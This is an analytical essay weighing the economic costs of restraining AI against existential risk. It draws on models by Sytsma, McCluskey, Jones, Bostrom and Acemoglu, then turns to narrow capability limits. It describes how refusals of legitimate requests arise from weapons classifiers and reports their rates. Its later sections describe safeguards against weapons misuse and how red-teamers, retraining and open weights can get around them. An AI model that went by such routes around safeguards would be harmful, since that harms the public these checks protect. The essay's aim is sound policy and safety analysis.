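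Anthropic had borrowed only $6.2 billion before the offering, but it had promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. At least $121 billion of that will go to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. In a pause these contracts would work much like debt. Anthropic must pay $70 billion within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, even if its sales stop growing. Each new contract raises the cost of adjustment, as Collingridge would have predicted. *Economic impact of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts American investment in data centres, AI hardware and networks at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

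CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI. A broad restriction on AI would threaten their whole business unless they could sell a safer substitute.

Customers would also lose from restraint. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which its customers kept. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. But some workers might gain from restraint, including colleagues and contractors who have lost work to AI. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

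### A world of tools and a world of agents

Company accounts don't measure what society as a whole would give up by holding AI back. The most detailed attempt to estimate that is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation. It compares two imaginary futures that start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job that a person can, carry out research by themselves and copy themselves.

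They differ in what counts as labour:

Tool World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × human workers)^0.65

Agent World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (human workers + ω × AI agents))^0.65

Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, and Sytsma lets it range from 1 to 10. Suppose an economy has as many agents as workers and builds no new factories. If each agent replaces one person, the labour force doubles and output rises by 57 percent. If each agent replaces ten people, output rises almost fivefold. The human population grows by less than 1 percent a year, but a country can add agents as fast as it can buy computers to run them.

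Technology improves through research, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, each agent does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. Sytsma also assumes computing hardware becomes 15 percent cheaper every year until its price reaches a floor. Agents can start to copy themselves at some date between 2026 and 2030, which Sytsma calls the take-off. Their number can then grow faster than the stock of hardware.

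Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of these values.

| Future | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its output was on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World, but this average was raised by a few simulations in which Agent World became hundreds or thousands of times richer. After twenty years, an economy growing by 5.8 percent a year would be only 2.1 times as large as one growing by 2.0 percent, and at the median rate of 4.6 percent it would be 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World because agents were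 inefficient and computing power was scarce.

Sytsma then calculated that the other benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth a one-time sum of 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for its slower growth. The lower figure, about $32 trillion for the United States, applies to a planner who strongly dislikes risk. The model includes no chance of disaster, so the only uncertainty is how rich Agent World becomes, and a cautious planner gives little weight to the few simulations in which it becomes extremely rich.

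The sum is modest for such a large difference in output because most of the gains come late. Sytsma discounts the future at 8 percent a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts as 21 cents in 2025. At the 2 percent that the EPA used for CFCs, it would count as 67 cents, and giving up agents would look much more expensive. The calculation also stops at 2045. When Sytsma allowed the difference in growth to continue after that, the required sum rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP.

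### When agents do nearly all the research

Most of the extra growth appeared only in simulations where agents did nearly all the research. Where they made up less than a quarter of researchers, the economy grew only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they made up at least 90 percent, Sytsma, in different passages, puts the growth advantage by 2045 at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year. Even in these economies, technological progress slowed in the late 2030s because the growing stock of knowledge made new ideas harder to find. It recovered after 2042, once there were enough agents to overcome this.

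This comparison can't show how much growth a country would lose by keeping agents out of research alone, because Sytsma sorted the simulations by how many agents ended up in research and did not test a rule that limited their number. Agents take over research when they are cheap and plentiful, and in those conditions they also do most of the ordinary work. The result seems to count against partial restraint, but it doesn't establish that a country that reserved half its research jobs for people would lose most of the benefit, though it might.

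### Assumptions that widen the gap

Sytsma assumes that the agents never pursue goals of their own or cause large-scale harm, and that people who lose their jobs to them move smoothly into other work or enjoy their leisure. Sytsma also assumes that energy shortages do not directly limit the number of agents. These assumptions are meant to give an upper bound on what agents could be worth, so the results are also close to the most that this kind of restraint could cost by 2045, within the model's other limits.

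Most of the variation in growth comes from three inputs that are among the least certain: how many agents a unit of computing hardware can run, how much research each agent can do, and what share of GDP goes into hardware. The number of agents per unit of hardware varies by a factor of a thousand. Sytsma calls the evidence on investment "weakly grounded", the values for the agents "highly speculative", and the date of take-off "pure speculation".

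The model may also underestimate output in Tool World. In the model, AI tools help only researchers, so software that lets an accountant handle more clients adds nothing to output. If tools had made every worker 20 percent more productive by 2045, output would be about 13 percent higher, and growth in Tool World would average about 2.6 percent a year instead of 2.0. A country that restricted agents but kept good tools would give up less than the model implies.

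Agent World may be less rich than projected. Sytsma treats an agent as a perfect replacement for a person, but acknowledges studies in which current AI works better alongside people than in place of them. If agents still need people for part of each job, the size of the human workforce will limit growth in Agent World too.

### What would a year's delay cost?

Restraint can also mean reaching the same technology later. Sytsma estimated the value of bringing the take-off forward by a year, which is roughly what a year's delay would cost. The table gives this value in multiples of one year's GDP.

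| Discount rate | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

At the 8 percent rate, the median is about 5 percent of GDP for each month, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. This estimate is probably too high because Sytsma's method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without any agents. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year accounts for about 0.2 of the median of 0.6.

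Sytsma also infers that safety measures that delay agents by about two years would cost as much as a very cautious planner would lose by doing without agents until 2045. That can't be literally true, because a country that waits two years still has agents for most of the period. The discrepancy arises because Sytsma compares a median value of delay with a loss calculated for someone who gives little weight to large gains.

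A simpler calculation counts only the growth that agents add. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose American output is $28 trillion a year and would grow by 5.8 percent a year with agents and 2.0 percent without them. If the country delays for one year, it grows by 2.0 percent in that year and by 5.8 percent in every year that follows. Its output is then permanently lower than it would have been by

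1 − 1.020 ÷ 1.058 = 3.6 percent.

The loss is 3.6 percent of output each year, so it grows with the economy, from about $1.1 trillion in the first year to $1.8 trillion in the tenth and $3.1 trillion in the twentieth. Discounted at 8 percent, twenty years of losses add up to about $16 trillion. At Sytsma's median growth rate for Agent World, 4.6 percent, the yearly loss is 2.5 percent of output and the total falls to about $10 trillion.

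The example assumes that the country never catches up. But during a delay, chips would keep getting cheaper and people would learn to use the AI they already had. If this made growth faster once the delay ended, the country would make up part of the loss.

### What a pause would do to share prices

Investors would react to a pause long before anyone could measure its effect on growth. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled their reaction in May 2026. In his scenario, governments decide late in 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, and companies cut spending on training new models by 90 percent. They keep selling their existing models, and customers use them more because computing power gets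 cheaper.

In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

| Sector | Value before the pause ($ trillion) | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 3 | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 8 | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 4 | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 22 | 34% | 24% |
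| Other companies | 35 | 12% | 1% |
| Whole index | 72 | 28% | 18% |

In McCluskey's model, a pause costs frontier AI companies the largest share of their value, but cloud companies lose more money, $7.5 trillion compared with $2.1 trillion for the frontier companies. AI businesses make up half the index in the model, so a pause would also hurt people who own them only through a pension fund. McCluskey may have undervalued the frontier companies. He put their combined value at $3 trillion in 2028, but by December 2026 investors already valued Anthropic alone at more than two-thirds of that.

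The length of the pause hardly changes how far the index falls. It falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four. The regulation that investors expect afterwards matters more. The index falls by 24.5 percent if they expect progress to resume at 75 percent of its unregulated speed, and by 30.3 percent if they expect only 30 percent.

The reason is that a share price depends on profits over many years, and in McCluskey's central case AI progresses at only half its unregulated speed after the pause. An extra year of pause lowers the speed from a half to a fifth for that year, a loss of 0.3 years of unregulated progress. Extending the pause from one year to four therefore loses 0.9 years. Regulation that cuts the speed from 75 to 30 percent of its unregulated level loses 0.45 years of progress every year, or 4.5 years over a decade.

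A pause would thus cost shareholders less if they trusted governments to lift most of the restrictions afterward. Trust would only partly reduce their losses, since the index falls by almost a quarter even when investors expect weak regulation. McCluskey also assumes that investors overreact at first, partly because some have borrowed to buy shares and have to sell. With CFCs, by contrast, restraint became cheaper because firms expected the limits to last. If AI investors expected the same, their losses would be larger, at least until companies found another way to earn the money.

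Two other assumptions each change the result by about nine percentage points, more than regulation does. They are how much of economic growth comes from AI and how much of AI's value depends on training new models instead of using existing ones. The index falls by 18.9 percent when McCluskey sets both low and by 35.9 percent when he sets both high.

All these figures depend on investors having very high expectations for AI. McCluskey supposes that without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040 and AI revenue to reach $200 trillion, about twice the world's current annual output. He offers this as a guess about what markets will believe. If investors expect less from AI, they will lose less from a pause.

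A fall in share prices is also a poor measure of the cost to society. Owners would lose $20 trillion on paper, but people who bought shares later would pay less for them. McCluskey expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without any AI regulation, so a pause would help many borrowers. The fall is a better guide to the opposition a government would face. He expects "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and voters who fear for their jobs to push in the opposite direction.

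### Why the estimates are so far apart

Some economists expect much less from AI. Sytsma cites a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. If so, delaying all of AI's contribution by one year would cost the United States $28 billion to $45 billion in the first year, compared with $1.1 trillion in the earlier example.

Acemoglu's estimate is close to the 0.2 points that AI adds in Tool World. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will replace people across the economy or only help them with some tasks. The cost of restraint is likely to rise with the danger. If AI only helps people, banning fully autonomous agents would cost little, because they would have added little to the economy. If it can replace people, restraint would be very expensive, but the systems would also be more powerful and probably more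 dangerous.

Some of the uncertainty is already shrinking. Sytsma allowed investment in computing hardware to be as low as 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly the worldwide share when the study appeared. Epoch AI puts the share in the United States at 1.4 percent. That figure includes buildings and networks as well as hardware, but it makes the lowest values look unlikely for the United States. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, or billions if they use more efficient ones. These estimates reduce the uncertainty about how many agents could run, but not about how much work each can do. Employers could help answer that second question by recording how much output changes when they give whole jobs to agents.

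The effect of agents on research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make slow progress if they cannot easily divide up their work and combine the results. Sytsma included a number for whether agents make new ideas easier or harder to find, and varied it only between −0.03 and 0.03. A change of 0.01 shifted the difference in growth by nearly a percentage point. Nobody has measured this number, because agents have not yet done research on the scale Sytsma imagines. Epoch AI has proposed a way to track how much of AI companies' research is automated, and comparing such a record with the companies' rate of progress would provide some of the missing evidence.

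Official growth figures may not soon show how much AI adds to growth. Epoch AI calculates that they have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. That error is larger than the whole effect Acemoglu expects from AI, but too small to hide growth of 5.8 percent a year.

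## How large a cost would the risk from AI justify?

Delaying AI agents by a year might cost the United States $10 trillion or more. The delay could still be worthwhile under the simple decision rule, because many AI researchers see some chance that AI will kill everyone (an existential risk). Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much people should give up to reduce this risk. In their models, the largest risk worth accepting ranges from about 2 percent to 97 percent, depending mainly on how much people would gain from greater wealth and longer lives.

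### Wealth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He chose the numbers for illustration. People should keep using the AI as long as

growth per year > risk per year × value of a year of life.

For Americans, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. At a 1 percent risk of death, another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss equal to 6 percent of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10 percent. But people value life more relative to money as they get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop using AI.

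How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making them better off. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to the wellbeing that a given level of consumption provides. Jones uses a standard family of them:

utility = *ū* + log *c*, if γ = 1

utility = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), if γ > 1

Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* is chosen so that a year of life today is worth 6.

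| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people are. They should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. People should then stop after four and a half years and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, they should never start, whatever their γ, because 2 percent of 6 is 12 percent, which is more than 10 percent.

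In a second model, people face the danger only once, when they switch the AI on. If they survive, the economy grows by 10 percent a year for ever instead of 2 percent. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where 7 is the most that a year of life can be worth and 1/*c* is the shortfall from not being infinitely rich. Jones discounts future years by 2 percent a year, half of it for ordinary deaths. The value of the whole future is then

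without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 342

The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 342 is more than 325, which means the risk must be below 4.9 percent. Suppose AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The discount rate then falls to 1.5 percent, the value of the future with AI rises to 458, and the largest acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

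| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business lobbyists, Jones (2025) rounded these results to 33 percent for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, and 25 percent if AI halves the death rate. The "2% or less" figure is right only for γ = 3.

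Longer lives make so much difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who could die from either cancer or AI cares about the total chance of dying, so a cure for cancer can directly offset a danger from AI.

Refusing the gamble means giving up 10 percent growth forever, but for people with γ = 2, that is worth doing to avoid a 5 percent chance of extinction. With growth of 5.8 percent, the average in Sytsma's simulations of an economy with AI agents, the largest acceptable risk under the same formula is 3.6 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those odds, people with γ = 2 should refuse an AI that only makes them richer but accept one that also doubles their lifespan.

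The right value of γ depends partly on people's preferences. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

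The choice in these models is between using the AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for safety research might be better than either.

### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Using that figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. The calculation places no value on future generations.

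He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. But the pandemic was short, and he admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 per person, while 4 percent of GDP is only about $3,400 per person. The comparison does show that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to save lives, but it doesn't show how many deaths the lost output prevented, since more than a million Americans died despite the precautions.

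The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore also accounts for how well the spending works. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or the spending hardly reduces it.

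These percentages look too high on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the baseline case, it would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula in the March 2025 draft appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. If both covered ten years, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

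That is a reason to distrust the percentages, but it doesn't make safety spending a waste. How much safety a year's GDP can buy is a guess, and the first few billion dollars may reduce risk far more per dollar than the average. A simpler test is how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. Spending $100 billion, which Jones considers easy to justify, costs each American about $300. It is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

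The same test applies to restraint. If a year's delay cost $10 trillion to $16 trillion, that would be about $30,000 to $50,000 per American. Valuing each life at $10 million, the delay would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the cost. Whether it would lower the chance that much depends on how researchers used the year.

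The value of a life is also open to dispute. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that the economist Judith Chevalier inferred a value nearer $750,000 from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk over twenty years is worth about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Even so, in *Existential AI risk* (2025), her written comment on the paper, Chevalier says it seems "incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, which is the paper's main conclusion.

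### The lives that delay would cost

Delaying AI also means more deaths if AI would have led to better medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this point. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette.

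He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, it would be 33 percent. It also depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses in many of his later calculations, the 97 percent falls to about 44 percent.

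A launch that beats never launching may still be worth postponing. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a successful launch. At a 20 percent risk of extinction, that chance is 80 percent of 2.5 percent, or 2 percentage points. His formula, without discounting, gives these best delays:

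| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety research can be a reason to launch AI at once, because people go on dying during a delay that does little to reduce the risk. Very fast research also makes a long delay unnecessary.

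Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the work. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point, then pausing for a few months or years. He warns that an early pause might achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again. Work might also move to military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward.

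A serious weakness of a late pause, though, is that it comes when restraint costs developers most, after they have spent the money and could begin to earn it back. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, since nobody has yet built such a system.

Critics have objected most strongly to his decision to count only the interests of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and many living people care about their descendants and about humanity's survival. He replies that he is working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He adds that governments mostly serve their present citizens, and that people who love their grandchildren also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. But people can favour their own generation and still give up something to prevent extinction. One critic proposed letting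 them sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this lengthens the acceptable delay from eight months to about eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

Another objection is that medicine may improve without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom finds that if death rates fall sharply before the launch, the best pause becomes longer, though usually not by much unless people care a great deal about the distant future. His critics reply that he never estimates how likely such progress is. If it is likely, delay would do much less harm than supposed.

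His test also measures only average life expectancy. Killing 97 percent of people would pass the test if the remaining 3 percent then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that, even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. The test also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a permanent tyranny. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

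### Adopting AI gradually

Countries can also restrain AI in some industries and use it in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one industry at a time. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become.

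In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is between one and five times that industry's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is therefore to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others as the estimated chance falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

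If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage when it fails, and a short delay gives up a smaller share of its benefits because most of them lie further in the future. But if a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The length of these delays depends on the model's assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption favours waiting. Gans (2024) examines the same choice and finds that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption may be better, especially where people can easily reverse it. The model that produces these delays also assumes that society can recover from a disaster and change course. Extinction would make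 that impossible, so 40 years is no guide to how long to delay a system that might kill everyone.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies left to themselves adopt a dangerous technology too quickly, because they keep the profits and bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong industries. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each industry on using the technology could correct this. Regulators who lack the information to set those taxes could instead temporarily ban the technology in the industries where it might do the most harm.

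### Why a worthwhile restraint can still fail

Suppose a year's delay costs Americans $16 trillion and lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At $10 million a life, the extra safety is worth about $33 trillion to them, so the delay easily passes a cost-benefit test. But nobody can spend that $33 trillion, because it is the value of a slightly better chance of survival for some 330 million people, none of whom will ever know whether the delay saved them. A government that delayed AI would have to find real money to compensate those who lost by it, as Britain did for its slave owners, while the delay slowed the growth of its tax revenue.

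The losers would know they had lost as soon as share prices fell, while the benefit would be spread thinly over present and future generations. Much of it would go to foreigners, who have no vote. Chevalier notes that Jones does not specify who should do the spending he recommends.

The people who run AI companies decide how fast to build, and they may also judge the risk differently from the public. In his talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might have logarithmic utility, which would lead them to accept a one-in-three risk. If so, they would willingly take a risk that most of their customers would refuse.

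People overcame such obstacles during Covid. They accepted a large economic loss because others were dying around them and they could reduce their own risk by staying at home. Staying at home would not protect anyone from a dangerous AI, and early action means accepting the loss before anyone has died. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on to fund safety research. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the spending should be at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. A tax that raised that much would fall mainly on a few very large companies, which would have good reason to fight it.

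## Can limits on particular AI abilities be cheap?

Delaying all advanced AI for a year could cost trillions of dollars because it would hold back useful abilities along with dangerous ones. A narrow capability limit removes or blocks one dangerous ability and leaves the rest. Developers have tried several such limits and published some of the costs. Blocking help with biological weapons has become very cheap. Attempts to remove hacking skills seem to have been cheap too, but most of the skill remained. Some American politicians also want to ban using AI to do AI research, which could cost a large part of what a general slowdown would, even though the ban sounds narrow.

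Limiting an AI model's abilities can take extra computing power, make the model worse at other tasks, or cause it to refuse legitimate requests. Developers can measure these drawbacks fairly well. They know much less about how many attacks a limit prevents, so they measure something easier, such as how many questions about dangerous biology the model can still answer.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

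Developers can keep a language model from learning about a subject by leaving the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they first searched every document for terms common in writing about hazardous biology. More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and stayed in. This left the rest for a small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, to read and either keep or remove.

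The second check used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model did. It also saved useful text, reducing the share of documents removed in the last phase of training to 5 percent, from the 9.4 percent that the word search alone would have removed.

The filter should add proportionally less computing to the training of larger models, because the computing it needs depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same text takes about a hundred times as much computing, so the same filter would add less than 0.01 percent.

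The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology. On questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Models can often guess correctly when they see the choices together. On the original test, always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent.

Filtering also lasted longer than earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Those safeguards wore off when people adapted a model for ordinary purposes, whereas filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge after such changes. Filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with the earlier safeguards. This durability is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers cannot take back the weights (the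 numbers that make up a trained model) after publishing them.

These results come from small models that were weak even for their size, and the tests used harmless factual questions as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Filtering limits what a model knows, but the model can still reason about information it receives later. A group with enough expertise and data could also teach it the missing material. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general science, which nobody would want to remove.

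Developers of biological models have used the same method. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released with its partners in 2025, learned from trillions of letters of DNA instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect only bacteria. Genetic databases already record which hosts a virus infects, so the exclusion needed hardly any computing. In the developers' tests, Evo 2 predicted the excluded viral sequences poorly, as they intended.

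This exclusion hinders legitimate virology. A model that knows little about human viruses can't help much with designing vaccines or altering viruses to carry useful genes into patients' cells. Someone studying the mutations behind inherited breast cancer probably loses very little. The exclusion makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, because Arc published the weights, which lets other people train the model further.

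### Blocking requests about weapons

A company that runs a model on its own computers can leave the model's knowledge intact and check what people ask it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system from Anthropic. It uses smaller AI models, called classifiers, to check requests and answers and stop an exchange that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples that AI generated from a written set of rules about what to block.

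The first published version increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent, a serious expense for a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the extra computing and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

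They describe how Anthropic made the system both stronger and cheaper. The company first replaced the classifier that read only requests with one that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. The new classifier missed fewer attacks but cost about 50 percent more than the old system. Anthropic then put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to the expensive one, so a false alarm by the cheaper classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

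The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose that running the expensive classifier on all traffic costs 1. The cheap one costs about a third as much and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so together they cost

1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43.

The first check accounts for most of this added computing. In the final version, that check is a probe, a simple formula that scans calculations the main model has already made for signs of harmful content, so it adds almost no computing.

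Only the first overhead figure in the table is a direct measurement. The others start from that figure and apply the savings that Cunningham and colleagues report. They are rough because the versions protected different models. A serious failure is an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Extra computing | Serious failures per million test queries |
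|---|---|---|
| First published system | 24% | 19 |
| Reads answers together with requests | about 36% | 9 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | about 7% | 9 |
| Uses probes | about 1% | Fewest |

In a trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. The earlier figure of 0.38 percent is not exactly comparable because it counted extra refusals in a sample of conversations. Some of the flagged requests were presumably dangerous, so the system should block an even smaller share of legitimate requests. But these are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. Biologists and chemists probably get far more refusals than the average user.

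Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on these systems, and none got the final version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the main testing programme defeated an intermediate version, but it took substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfect and that attackers usually adapt. The classifiers cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can leave them out.

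The fall in cost resembles what happened with CFCs. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons, so it adopted extra protections early. Anthropic then had a strong reason to find a cheaper safeguard, because the one it had accepted was expensive. Part of the improvement would probably have come anyway, since the later classifiers used newer, more efficient models. Still, judging this kind of restraint by the cost of the first version would have meant overestimating its later cost many times over.

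At that price, even a small reduction in danger is enough to justify a limit. Suppose that blocking weapons requests costs Americans $1 billion a year. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the block is worthwhile if it prevents an average of 100 deaths a year. Removing a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people would prevent that many.

### Moonshot tries to remove hacking skills

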